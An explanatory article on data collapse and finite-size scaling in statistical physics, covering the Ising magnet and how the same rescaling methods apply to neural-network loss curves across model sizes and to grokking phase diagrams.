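# Data collapse from statistical physics applied to neural scaling laws and grokking

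## How does data collapse work in statistical physics?

Data collapse is a test of whether systems of different sizes obey the same law. Researchers measure the same curve at several sizes, rescale the axes by powers of the size, and check whether the curves then fall on top of one another. Physicists have used the method for decades to study phase transitions, and machine-learning researchers have recently applied it to neural scaling laws and grokking.

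A neural scaling law is an empirical power law describing how a network's loss, its average prediction error, falls as parameters, training data or compute grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that doubling a language model's parameters multiplied its loss by about 0.95. Later versions of the law add a floor that remains at any scale and apply the power law only to the loss above it, called the reducible loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes even this form as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

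Grokking happens when a network generalises only long after it has fitted its training data. In one run reported in *Grokking* (Power, Burda et al., 2022), a small network learning division modulo 97 got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on examples outside the training set.

### The Ising magnet

The standard example for learning data collapse is the two-dimensional Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. It is an L × L grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), whose energy is lower when neighbouring spins point the same way. Temperature is the control parameter, which one varies to cross the phase transition. The magnetisation m, the average of all the spins, is the order parameter, which distinguishes the two phases. On an infinite grid, m is zero above a critical temperature Tc of about 2.269 (in units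 of the coupling between neighbours) and non-zero below it.

The relative distance from that critical point is τ = (T − Tc)/Tc. As the temperature rises to Tc, the magnetisation falls to zero as |τ|^β, and Onsager's exact solution gives the critical exponent β = 1/8. The correlation length ξ, roughly the distance over which fluctuations of the spins stay related, grows without limit near Tc as |τ|^(−ν), with ν = 1 for this model.

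A finite grid only approximates this behaviour. Its magnetisation curve is smooth, and in a simulation the whole grid occasionally flips from mostly up to mostly down, so one averages |m| or m² instead of m. In the simulations shown in the lecture notes *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011), below Tc the average of m² settles at a non-zero value as the grid grows. It falls as L^(−2) above Tc and as L^(−1/4) exactly at Tc. The theory of finite-size scaling explains this pattern.

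Close to the critical point ξ dwarfs the spacing between spins. The hypothesis is that the size of the grid then matters only through the ratio L/ξ. If L is much larger than ξ, the magnetisation takes its infinite-grid value; if L is smaller, L replaces ξ as the length that sets the behaviour. Below Tc this reads

m = |τ|^β G(L/ξ),

where G is an unknown function that levels off when L/ξ is large. Now, ξ is proportional to |τ|^(−ν), so L/ξ depends only on the combination x = τ L^(1/ν). The factor in front can be rewritten with the same combination, since |τ|^β = L^(−β/ν) |x|^β. Absorb |x|^β into the unknown function and the result is

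m = L^(−β/ν) F(τ L^(1/ν)).

F is the scaling function, and the form holds both above and below Tc. At τ = 0 it makes m proportional to L^(−1/8), so m² is proportional to L^(−1/4), as in the simulations. Physicists first proposed the form on phenomenological grounds and later derived it from renormalisation-group theory, the theory of how a system's description changes with the scale of observation.

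For example, a grid with L = 16 at τ = −1/16 and another with L = 64 at τ = −1/64 both have x = −1 when ν = 1. Their magnetisations therefore contain the same unknown number F(−1), which cancels in their ratio, so the larger grid's magnetisation must be 4^(−1/8), or about 0.84, times the smaller grid's. Mean-field theory, which replaces each spin's neighbours by their average, gives β = 1/2 instead. Rescaling with that value and ν = 1 would put the two points at the same x but with heights 68 per cent apart, and the collapse would visibly fail.

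### Finding the exponents from the data

Usually nobody knows the exponents beforehand. Investigators therefore run the procedure backwards, adjusting Tc, ν and β until the curves agree as well as they can, and for a long time the judge of agreement was the eye. Bhattacharjee and Seno (2001), in *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling*, proposed a number to replace it. They write the scaling form as m = L^d f(τ/L^c), so that for the Ising magnetisation d is −β/ν and c is −1/ν. (Their d is an exponent, not a dimension.) Their measure is

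P_b = (1/𝒩) Σ_p Σ_(j≠p) Σ_i | L_j^(−d) m_ij − E_p(L_j^(−c) τ_ij) |.

One picks a size p, rescales its data and interpolates between the points to get a reference curve E_p. One then measures how far the rescaled points i of every other size j lie from that curve, counting only points in the range where the two sets overlap. One repeats this with each size as the reference, and 𝒩 is the total number of comparisons. Perfect collapse gives P_b = 0. The best exponents minimise P_b, and the width of the minimum gives an error bar.

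Bhattacharjee and Seno tested this on two exactly solved models, using the specific heat at sizes 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. For the one-dimensional six-vertex model, which has a first-order transition, the exact values are d = 1 and c = −1. Minimisation gave 0.997 ± 0.04 for d and 0.98 ± 0.06 for the magnitude of c. For the two-dimensional dimer model, which has a continuous transition, they obtained d = 0.5 ± 0.03 and c = −0.945 ± 0.02, against exact values of 0.5 and −1. The dimer estimate of c is nearly three error bars from the exact value, so the width of the minimum evidently does not capture every source of error, even when the data have no noise.

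They also found that no choice of power-law exponents made the specific heat curves of the two-dimensional Ising model collapse well, because the specific heat diverges logarithmically. The curves did collapse well when they used logarithms instead of powers.

P_b has two limitations. Its values for the six-vertex data (0.057) and the dimers (0.012) are small, but its definition gives no threshold above which a collapse has failed. P_b also measures distance on the rescaled axis, so a large enough d shrinks all the data towards zero, and the mismatch shrinks too. The search therefore has to stay near a sensible starting point.

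When a fit uses the measurement errors, its quality can be judged by χ², the squared misfit in units of the error bars, which should be near 1 per degree of freedom. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* fits one polynomial to all the rescaled points. For the Ising susceptibility (how strongly the magnetisation responds to a weak external field) on grids from 64 to 512, a fourth-order polynomial gave a χ² per degree of freedom of about 0.9, with Tc = 2.26921 ± 0.00002 and ν = 0.9985 ± 0.0011. The exponent γ, which governs how the susceptibility diverges, was 1.750 ± 0.002, compared with the exact value of 7/4. This is about as good as the method gets. However, the fit adjusted these three physical quantities and five polynomial coefficients, and the analyst also chose the window around Tc, which the notes recommend adjusting until the data collapse well. Adjusting the window is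 reasonable when the scaling form is already well established, but if the form itself is in question, doing so removes some of the evidence that could have counted against it.

Adding the L = 32 grid raised χ² to about 2 and made the estimate of Tc about three error bars too high. This happened because the formula is exact only in the limit of large L. Smaller systems deviate from it by terms called corrections to scaling, which shrink as an additional power of L. One can include a factor (1 + a L^(−ω)) to account for them, but this adds two parameters to fit, a and ω. If the main exponents are about the same with and without the correction, they are probably right.

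### Locating a transition, and telling what kind it is

It helps to find the critical point before collapsing anything. The Binder cumulant does this without any exponents. With angle brackets for averages, it is

U = (3/2) (1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / 3⟨m²⟩²),

though many authors drop the factor 3/2. On a large grid U tends to 1 in the ordered phase and to 0 in the disordered one. Near Tc the powers of L in ⟨m⁴⟩ and ⟨m²⟩² cancel, which leaves a function of x alone, so at x = 0 the curves for all sizes pass through the same value. Where they cross is the critical point. In practice the crossings drift somewhat with size, and one extrapolates. The same crossing test reappears in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), with an order parameter taken from a neural network.

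Biswas and Sen (2024), in *Virtual walks and phase transitions in two dimensional BChS model*, simulated a model of opinion formation on grids of 12 to 64 sites a side. They took the critical noise level from the Binder crossings, collapsed the Binder curves to get ν = 1.0 ± 0.05, and then collapsed the order parameter to get β = 0.125 ± 0.001. Both values match those of the Ising magnet. Because each step fits only one new quantity, the results are much harder to fudge than if all three were fitted freely at once. The error on β treats ν as fixed, though, so it understates the real uncertainty.

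A good collapse does not reveal what kind of transition one has. The six-vertex example is first-order, meaning that the order parameter jumps and the correlation length stays finite, and its curves collapse perfectly well. What differs is how fast features grow with size. The peak of the susceptibility is the usual thing to watch:

| As the system grows | Continuous transition | First-order transition | Crossover |
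|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation length at the transition | diverges | stays finite | stays finite |
| Height of the susceptibility peak | grows as L^(γ/ν) | grows in proportion to volume | levels off |
| Width of the peak | shrinks as L^(−1/ν) | shrinks as 1/volume | levels off |

A crossover is a change that stays smooth however large the system becomes. The best-known case is the change from hot quark–gluon plasma to ordinary nuclear matter in the early universe. In *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition*, Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2006) simulated this change in volumes differing by a factor of eight. A first-order transition would have made the susceptibility peak eight times higher in the largest volume than in the smallest. The peak's height did not depend on volume, so they concluded that the universe went through a crossover.

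Other cases are harder to classify. Quadrupling the side of a two-dimensional system raises the peak about 11-fold at an Ising-type transition and 16-fold at a first-order one, and the difference can be hard to see at modest sizes. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* describes a magnet with competing interactions whose transition is first-order, so the peak of its specific heat should grow as L². Up to about L = 64, however, it grows as roughly L^1.2, which could be mistaken for a continuous transition with an unusual exponent. *Finite size scaling study of Nf=4 finite density QCD on the lattice* (2013) simulated four types of quark and, with the volumes available, could not distinguish a weak first-order transition from a crossover at one of the couplings studied. *The QCD phase diagram for three-flavor Möbius domain-wall fermions* (2026) found a peak growing as the 0.39 power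 of the side length, whereas a first-order transition requires the power 3 and a continuous one 1.966. It concludes that the transition is "most likely" a crossover, but the slow growth remains unexplained.

### Collapse without a critical point

The algebra behind data collapse does not require phases or a critical point, though everything so far has used a critical point. Suppose a quantity y depends on x and on size L, and that multiplying L by any factor λ and x by λ^b multiplies y by λ^a. Mathematicians call such a relation homogeneous. Choosing λ = 1/L gives y = L^a F(x/L^b), so the curves for different L collapse when y/L^a is plotted against x/L^b.

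Spreading dye is an example of data collapse, with the diffusion coefficient D in the role of size. *Why dimensional analysis works* (Maruoka, 2026) plots concentration against time at a fixed position for D = 1, 10 and 50, and gets three different curves. The natural length is √(Dt), where t is the elapsed time. The three curves become one when position is divided by this length, and concentration is multiplied by it and divided by the total amount of dye. The exponents come from the units of measurement, with no fitting. Similarly, for right-angled triangles of every size, area divided by the hypotenuse squared is a single function of height divided by hypotenuse. This is why *Dynamic Scaling, Data-collapse and Self-Similarity in Mediation-Driven Attachment Networks* (2018) calls collapse a "litmus test for similarity", which is a much weaker property than criticality.

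A pure power law is even weaker evidence. If y = A x^(−r) L^(−s), then plotting y L^u against x L^v gives a single straight line on logarithmic axes whenever u = s − rv. Every v has a u that works, so such data always collapse and cannot determine both exponents. The same limitation applies to neural network loss curves that follow such a power law. Both exponents can be identified only if the curves bend. Even then, the collapsed plot is not unique, because multiplying its vertical axis by any function of the rescaled horizontal coordinate keeps the curves together, as *SOC computer simulations* (2013) points out.

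Biswas and Sen report both kinds of collapse in one paper. Besides the critical analysis, they let each simulated agent's opinions drive a walker along a line, and found that the distributions of distance travelled at different times also collapse, with time in place of size. They show results for noise levels slightly below and slightly above the critical one. The exponents are ordinary for walks, with distance scaling roughly with time in the ordered phase and with its square root in the disordered phase, as for any random walk.

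This confusion has affected neuroscience, where some researchers took power laws and collapsing curves in bursts of neural firing as a sign that the brain sits at a critical point. Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, simulated a network of spiking neurons away from any transition. Disturbances died out within milliseconds, whereas near a critical point they linger. Burst sizes and durations still followed power laws close to the "critical" ones, and the average burst shapes still collapsed onto one curve. However, the exponents did not satisfy the relation that theory predicts at a critical point. The measured size and duration exponents implied a third exponent of 2.64, but Touboul and Destexhe measured it as 1.50. Checking relations between exponents can therefore show that a system is not critical even when its curves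 collapse. Varying the control parameter can also show this, because a critical collapse has to be centred on one particular value of it.

### Finite-size scaling in untrained networks

Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, found that untrained neural networks show the kind of data collapse seen near a critical point. They fed two different inputs into a stack of fully connected layers with random weights and measured how similar the two signals became from layer to layer. Their order parameter ρ is one minus the correlation between the signals. Once the signals coincide, no later layer can separate them, so ρ = 0 is an absorbing state, which Muzzi, Cortes and colleagues (2024), in *Principal component analysis of absorbing state phase transitions*, define as a state that the dynamics cannot leave.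 Depth corresponds to time, and the control parameter is the spread of the random weights. The signals merge when the spread is small and stay apart when it is large.

At the critical spread, for widths n from 50 to 400 units and averages over 10,000 runs, ρ after l layers followed

ρ ≈ n^(−1) f(l/n).

Tamai and colleagues explain this with the equation dρ/dl = −(μ/n)ρ − κρ². Substituting ρ = r/n and l = ns removes the width n, leaving dr/ds = −μr − κr². They fitted only μ, which is less fitting than most collapses need. They calculated κ from theory, and the powers of n come from an argument that the leading effect of finite width is of order 1/n. The collapse depends on being at the critical point. Away from it, the equation gains a term proportional to ρ that does not shrink with width, so the curves for different widths would separate at a fixed distance from criticality.

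Tamai and colleagues have weaker evidence for convolutional networks, in which units connect only to nearby ones. They borrowed the exponents of directed percolation, the most common class of absorbing transitions, and chose the critical spread to make the curves collapse. The curves come from networks of one width at different spreads, so they provide little evidence about the effect of size. In one dimension, the rescaled curves also tilt away from each other, which Tamai and colleagues attribute to two signals almost never becoming exactly identical. In a separate analysis of training, they found that tuning a deep network to the phase boundary was necessary but not sufficient for the best generalisation.

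## Do the loss curves of neural networks collapse across model sizes?

The loss curves of neural networks do collapse across model sizes, provided that researchers change the training length and the optimiser settings with size in the right way. A simpler collapse came first, in overfitting. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). They stopped each run when its loss on unseen text no longer fell, and compared that loss with what the same model reached on practically unlimited data:

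δL = L(N, D)/L(N, ∞) − 1 ≈ [1 + (N/Nc)^0.74 · Dc/D]^0.103 − 1.

L is now the loss, N the number of parameters and D the dataset size in tokens, while Nc and Dc are constants. Overfitting depends on N and D only through the combination N^0.74/D, so the overfitting curves for different dataset sizes should fall on one line when plotted against it. A model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data to keep overfitting the same.

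The formula has four fitted constants: Nc, Dc and two exponents, 0.076 and 0.103, whose ratio is 0.74. Its shape rests partly on an assumption, which Kaplan and colleagues called speculative, that overfitting shrinks as 1/D for large datasets. The formula did not fit runs on the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens. One pass through that dataset took only 40 updates of the model, and Kaplan and colleagues suggested that such a tiny dataset might belong to a different regime.

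### Collapsing whole training curves

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked whether the entire loss curve keeps its shape as models grow. They trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to predict the next pixel in small grey images from the CIFAR-5M dataset or the next character in records of chess games. These models had about 10 million to 80 million parameters. They also trained simpler, seven-layer networks to learn an artificial mathematical function.

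The normalised curve is

ℓ(x, N) = [L(x t*, N) − L0] / [L(t*, N) − L0],

where t* is the number of tokens on which a model of size N trains, x is the fraction of training done and L0 is the estimated floor. In words, it is the reducible loss divided by its own final value.

To find t*, Qiu and colleagues first trained models of every size at a constant learning rate (the size of each update), with five random seeds. They found which size gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute, and fitted a power law, t* proportional to N^γ. They then got L0 by fitting a power law plus a constant to the final losses. The rescaling uses three fitted numbers that all sizes share: γ, the constant in front of N^γ, and L0. They didn't choose any of these by adjusting the curves until they overlapped, which makes this a harder test than many collapses in physics. However, the rescaling also divides each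 run's loss by that run's final loss. In the magnet, a single exponent has to set the heights for all sizes, whereas here every curve passes through 1 at x = 1 by construction. Agreement near the end of training is therefore very weak evidence of a collapse, and the main evidence has to come from earlier in training.

Qiu and colleagues used the collapse deviation Δ(x), the standard deviation of ℓ across sizes and seeds divided by its mean, to measure how closely the curves agreed. They compared it with a noise floor σ(x), the relative spread of the reducible loss when the same model is trained with different seeds. At a constant learning rate, Δ was necessarily zero at the end of training and about equal to σ through most of the rest, so the curves varied across sizes about as much as they would from a change of seed alone.

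When the learning rate decayed to zero during training, the curves matched even more closely. Δ fell below σ for up to the last half of training, meaning that models of different sizes agreed better than repeated runs of one model. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. It happens because dividing a run's reducible loss by its own final value cancels most of the noise, since the noise at the two times is correlated. For example, if an unlucky seed leaves a run's reducible loss 2 per cent above average at x = 0.8 and 1.5 per cent above average at the end, the ratio is off by only about 0.5 per cent. Dividing by the average final loss for that size would leave the full 2 per cent error.

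Learning-rate decay helps because it makes late updates small, so they add little new noise between x and the end. Qiu and colleagues predicted that Δ would shrink as √(η(1 − s)), where η is the current learning rate and s is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, divided by the sum over the whole run. Their measurements closely matched this prediction across several schedules.

Comparing Δ with σ is a little generous, because the noise cancels in Δ but not in σ. A stricter test would compare Δ with the spread of normalised curves from a single size. Still, Δ includes any systematic difference between sizes, so a small Δ halfway through training does mean those differences are small.

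### Deriving the collapse from power laws

Most of this follows from the usual form of a neural scaling law. Suppose that at a constant learning rate the average loss is

L = L0 + t^(−a) + N^(−b),

in units that make the constants in front equal to 1. Training compute is roughly 6tN operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Substituting t = c/(6N), where c is the budget, and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

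a t^(−a) = b N^(−b).

With r = b/a, this means t^(−a) = r N^(−b) at the best training length, so t* is proportional to N^(b/a). After a fraction x of training, the first term of the reducible loss is r x^(−a) N^(−b). The normalised curve is then

ℓ = [r x^(−a) N^(−b) + N^(−b)] / [r N^(−b) + N^(−b)] = (r x^(−a) + 1)/(r + 1).

N has dropped out, so the collapse is exact.

For example, if a = b = 0.5, then t* = N. A model with N = 100 has a reducible loss of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 a quarter of the way through training and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 at the end, a ratio of 1.5. With N = 10,000, both losses are ten times smaller, so the ratio is still 1.5. The table adds three departures from this recipe.

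| Training length | Floor subtracted | ℓ at x = 1/4, N = 100 | ℓ at x = 1/4, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | correct | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| N^1.2 | correct | 1.39 | 1.28 |
| N | 0.1 too low | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| 10N | correct | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The collapse fails if either the exponent or the floor is wrong. Qiu and colleagues confirmed this for the floor on the image task, where offsets far from the fitted L0 separated the curves. But training every model ten times too long still gives a perfect collapse, onto a different curve. The collapse therefore tests whether training length grows at the right rate with model size, but not whether the lengths themselves are efficient.

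This derivation does not involve a critical point. For any positive a and b, the reducible loss can be written as N^(−b) times a function of t/N^(b/a), the same homogeneous form that makes the curves for spreading dye collapse. The loss curve bends because the N^(−b) term eventually dominates, so the data can determine both exponents, which would not be possible with a pure power law. Qiu and colleagues compare their result with the Ising magnet, but the resemblance is only in the rescaling.

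One could object that the derivation assumes the power laws it is meant to explain, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they take these laws as given. They also proved a partial converse, that smooth loss curves can collapse in this way only if the best reducible loss attainable with a given amount of compute follows a power law. A collapse is therefore some evidence for the power law over the range tested. That range is modest, since the eightfold increase in parameters on the chess task corresponds to roughly 65 times the compute. L0 is also defined as the floor that makes the results look most like a power law. Finally, the proof assumes that the best stopping point lies inside each curve, which can fail when the learning rate reaches zero exactly at the end of training, as it did in most of their experiments.

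More surprisingly, the curves still collapse when a decaying learning rate changes their shapes so much that they are no longer sums of power laws. Each learning rate schedule has its own universal curve. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simple model of training noise. Each update uses a small sample of the data, and the resulting noise raises the loss in proportion to the learning rate times the variance of the updates' direction and size. On the image task, they found that the ratio of this variance to the reducible loss depended almost entirely on x and hardly at all on N. Changing the schedule therefore multiplies the curves for all model sizes by about the same factor at each x, so they still collapse.

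Using runs at a constant learning rate and one fitted constant, 0.21, this model predicted loss curves on the image task for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. It treats the loss as approximately quadratic and omits a term that appears in the derivation. On the artificial function, restoring that term sometimes made the predictions worse, which Qiu and colleagues found puzzling. The derivation may therefore not fully explain why the model predicts well.

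### Breaking the collapse on purpose

In the runs that collapsed, Qiu and colleagues used μP, a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rates as its layers widen. When they instead used the same learning rate at every width on the artificial function, the curves separated. This happened even among the smaller networks, where the final losses alone would not have revealed a problem because they were virtually the same under both methods.

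On the chess task, Qiu and colleagues changed the training length instead, raising γ from its estimated best value of 1.02 to 1.2. The normalised curves of larger models shifted downwards, as in the worked example, where 1.39 became 1.28. Final losses got only slightly worse. They fitted a new L0 for each of these altered sets of runs, so an outdated L0 cannot have broken the collapse.

They also suggest choosing γ to make the curves collapse as well as possible. This could find the right training length with little compute, since it uses whole curves and not just the best points. But the collapse would then no longer be independent evidence that γ was right, just as a physicist who tunes an exponent for the best overlap cannot count that overlap as confirmation of the exponent.

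Nearly all these experiments made models larger by widening them. When Qiu and colleagues added layers instead, the chess curves still roughly collapsed, with a small shift. They were unsure whether the shift would vanish in larger models.

### Language models with billions of parameters

In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ordinary language models, where width, depth, batch size and other settings all change together. They found that three things must match across model sizes for the loss curves to collapse: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter (a common estimate of the compute-optimal value is about 20), and the timescale of AdamW, a widely used training algorithm. This timescale is roughly the share of the run over which AdamW averages its updates. It equals the batch size divided by the product of the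 learning rate, the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and the total number of training tokens.

The timescale matters more than the individual values that determine it. When Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay or batch size in models with 610 million parameters, runs with the same timescale had very similar normalised curves.

The researchers then trained a family of models called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. At 80, the loss curves collapsed tightly. At 20, the curves deviated slightly early in training, which the researchers attributed to differences in how long the learning rate took to warm up. At 234, the larger models' curves drifted away from the collapse late in training because their loss on training data improved more than expected, while their loss on unseen data improved as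 expected. Meta's Llama-2 models differ in both tokens per parameter and timescale, and their curves did not collapse.

A collapse of the loss curves does not show that the training settings are the best available, so Bergsma and colleagues go too far in describing it as a signature of compute-efficient training. In their experiments, collapse requires only that the settings match across models, and a family of models that all shared the same poor timescale should collapse too. The tightest collapse in Celerity was at 80 tokens per parameter, four times the usual compute-optimal value. A failed collapse is still a good reason to suspect that something is scaling badly.

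Bergsma and colleagues divided the whole loss by its final value, without subtracting a floor, and found that this aligned the curves best. But according to Qiu and colleagues' derivation, leaving in a floor rules out an exact collapse. A large floor may partly explain the difference, because it flattens all the curves. With a floor of 10 left in the worked example, the values at x = 1/4 become 1.010 and 1.001, which look close on a plot only because both curves barely rise above 1. How closely the curves appear to overlap is therefore a poor way to compare the two papers.

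The practical results are better evidence because they involve predictions that could have been wrong. In one faulty Celerity run, with 1.8 billion parameters, the smoothed loss curve began to rise only after 90 per cent of training. Comparing it with the normalised curve of the 500-million-parameter model showed that the two had started to diverge at around 60 per cent, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. This led Bergsma and colleagues to a numerical error in the loss code that occurred only at certain batch sizes per machine. After they fixed it and restarted from before the divergence, the run followed the smaller model's curve closely.

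This is a single incident, but a convincing one. The method needs a small adjustment during a run, because the final loss it divides by is not yet known. Bergsma and colleagues instead chose the divisor that best aligned the curves between 25 and 50 per cent of training. A fault that began within that window might alter the divisor, which would make the fault partly harder to see.

The same method can shorten the search for good settings. Researchers can train a small model, with perhaps 100 million parameters, using the schedule, tokens per parameter and timescale planned for the large one. They then train the large model part of the way and find the divisor that best fits its curve to the small model's. That divisor is the predicted final loss. Bergsma and colleagues tried this when choosing the weight decay, using a formula fitted to curves from 111-million-parameter models in place of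 new small runs. They could pick a setting almost as good as the best after 30 per cent of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10 per cent for one with 3.3 billion. Picking the run with the lowest loss at that point also worked early on for the larger model, but failed for the smaller one.

### Changing the recipe

All these predictions hold within one training recipe, where the architecture, data and training method stay essentially the same and only the scale changes. A new recipe can lower the loss at every size, but the normalised curves would not show this because each still ends at 1.

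*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the record for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The models differ in much more than size, so this acceleration doesn't contradict a collapse, and a collapse could not have been used to forecast it.

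The exact size of the acceleration is less certain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the test sample was small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the acceleration happened because OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research at once and scaled up its training after a long delay.

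Changes in the training recipe can be large enough to matter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12, and better model designs had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. They had to measure this with benchmark questions, because a model's loss on any fixed text also depends on how closely its training data resemble that text.

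## What do the grokking phase diagrams of Liu et al. show, and are they a data collapse?

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) mapped which training settings make a small network generalise promptly, generalise late, memorise without generalising, or fail to learn. Their phase diagrams are not a data collapse, because each diagram comes from a task of one size and the paper does not rescale curves across sizes. However, the paper's theory of how much training data a network needs implies a rescaling by size that experiments could test.

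### A toy model of addition

The toy model learns ordinary addition of the numbers from 0 to p − 1. Each number i has a trainable vector E_i, called its embedding. To add i and j, the model sums their embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that has to produce the answer. The output is Dec(E_i + E_j). Since i + j and j + i give the decoder the same input, there are p(p + 1)/2 different pairs, or 55 for p = 10. The model trains on a fraction f of them.

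If E_5 + E_9 equals E_6 + E_8, the decoder gets the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8. Once it has learned that 6 + 8 = 14, it also answers 5 + 9 correctly, even if 5 + 9 was not in the training data. Four embeddings related like this form a parallelogram, which is correct if the numbers themselves have equal sums, as 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 do. The representation quality index (RQI) is the number of correct parallelograms that the embeddings form, divided by the number possible. It is 1 when the embeddings lie in order along a straight line with equal spacing, and almost always 0 when they are random.

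At p = 10, with one-dimensional embeddings, the accuracy that Liu and colleagues calculated from the parallelograms closely matched the networks' actual accuracy. With more dimensions, the RQI can be too strict. If the embeddings lined up in one dimension and were random in the others, the RQI would be near 0 even if the decoder had learned to ignore the random dimensions.

### How training data fix the embeddings

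The training data determine which parallelograms have to form. If 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 are both training pairs, the decoder must give the same output for both. Assuming it never gives the same output for two different inputs, E_5 + E_9 must equal E_6 + E_8. Each such requirement is a linear equation, and with enough of them the only solution is the evenly spaced line.

In an example with p = 6, seven of the 21 pairs are enough: 0 + 4 and 1 + 3; 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3; 0 + 2 and 1 + 1. (The paper counts eight because it lists 2 + 4 twice.) These give four equations for six embeddings, which leaves only the line's position and scale undetermined.

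To describe how the embeddings move during training, Liu and colleagues replaced the real loss, which also depends on the decoder, with an effective loss that depends only on the embeddings:

ℓ_eff = (1/n) Σ |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² / Σ_k |E_k|².

The first sum runs over the n parallelograms that the training data require. Without the denominator, the embeddings could satisfy every equation by shrinking to zero.

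Under this loss, any arrangement of the embeddings is a mixture of patterns, each of which decays as e^(−λt) at its own rate λ. Two of the patterns have λ = 0 and never decay, because the equations still hold when the whole line is shifted or stretched. The embeddings therefore take about 1/(λ3 η) steps to line up, where λ3 is the third-smallest rate and η is the learning rate. If the training data leave anything besides the line's position and scale undetermined, λ3 is also zero and the line never forms.

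For p = 10, the calculated probability that a random training set fixes the line rises steeply around f = 0.4. Above about the same value of f, the trained networks could reach an RQI of 0.95 within 10,000 steps, and the number of steps they needed climbed rapidly as f fell towards it. The prediction depends only on which equations the training data supply, so nothing in it was adjusted to match the networks. That makes it a better test than many fits with free exponents, although results at a single size cannot distinguish a phase transition from a crossover.

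The theory predicted timing less accurately. It correctly predicted that networks need fewer steps when f is larger, because λ3 increases with f, but its predictions for the number of steps and the embeddings' paths towards the line matched the experiments only qualitatively. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the effective loss leaves out the decoder, which in a real network learns alongside the embeddings.

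They explain late generalisation as a competition between the embeddings and the decoder, in which a decoder that learns too fast memorises the training pairs before the embeddings have lined up. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, objected that grokking also occurs in a two-layer network with no trainable embeddings. However, Gromov's network receives each number as a vector with a single 1 in it, so its first layer looks up a trainable vector for each number and adds the two vectors, much as the toy model does. This weakens the objection, but the experiment still shows that grokking needs neither separate learning rates for the embeddings and decoder nor weight decay.

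### Four phases

For the phase diagrams, Liu and colleagues fixed the training data and varied the settings of the optimiser. They sorted each run into one of four phases, using 90 per cent accuracy as the threshold for success:

| Phase | Fits training data within 100,000 steps | Generalises within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
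| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

These are phases in a looser sense than those of a magnet, because their borders depend on chosen cutoffs. Changing the maximum delay for comprehension to 2,000 steps would move the border with grokking, even though every network would behave as before. A longer time limit could also reclassify some memorisation as grokking.

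The first diagram plots the decoder's learning rate against the embeddings' learning rate, both ranging from 10^(−5) to 10^(−2). A fast decoder with slow embeddings memorises. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings generalises, but late. Comprehension requires embeddings that learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

Three more diagrams keep the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and vary the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. Two are for addition, one with the answer treated as a vector to approximate and the other with it treated as a class to choose. The third is for combining permutations of three objects, where the embeddings are matrices that the model multiplies. All three contain the four phases. A decoder with a high learning rate memorises if its weight decay is low and ends in confusion if its weight decay is high. Grokking lies between comprehension and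 memorisation.

The training set was 45 of the 55 pairs for addition (f = 0.82) and 24 of the 36 for permutations (f = 0.67). None of these diagrams has f or p as an axis, so they do not show the threshold at f = 0.4. In a separate experiment on permutations, Liu and colleagues found a threshold near f = 0.5. In that experiment, the parallelograms accounted for only part of the accuracy, so the networks must also have generalised in some other way.

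They then trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, with 256-dimensional embeddings. Varying the decoder's learning rate and weight decay again produced all four phases. A moderate amount of weight decay sped up generalisation considerably, whereas the toy model did not need any. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the larger embeddings explain this difference, because a network with so much spare capacity needs weight decay to guide it towards simpler solutions. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, could completely remove the delay in generalisation.

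The last diagram is for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. To get a network to grok on it, Liu et al. cut the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000, made the initial weights much larger than usual, and counted a run as generalising if it reached only 60 per cent accuracy. The four phases appeared again, but memorisation, which was at high learning rates in the toy model, was now at low weight decay and low learning rates for the last layer, which stood in for the decoder.

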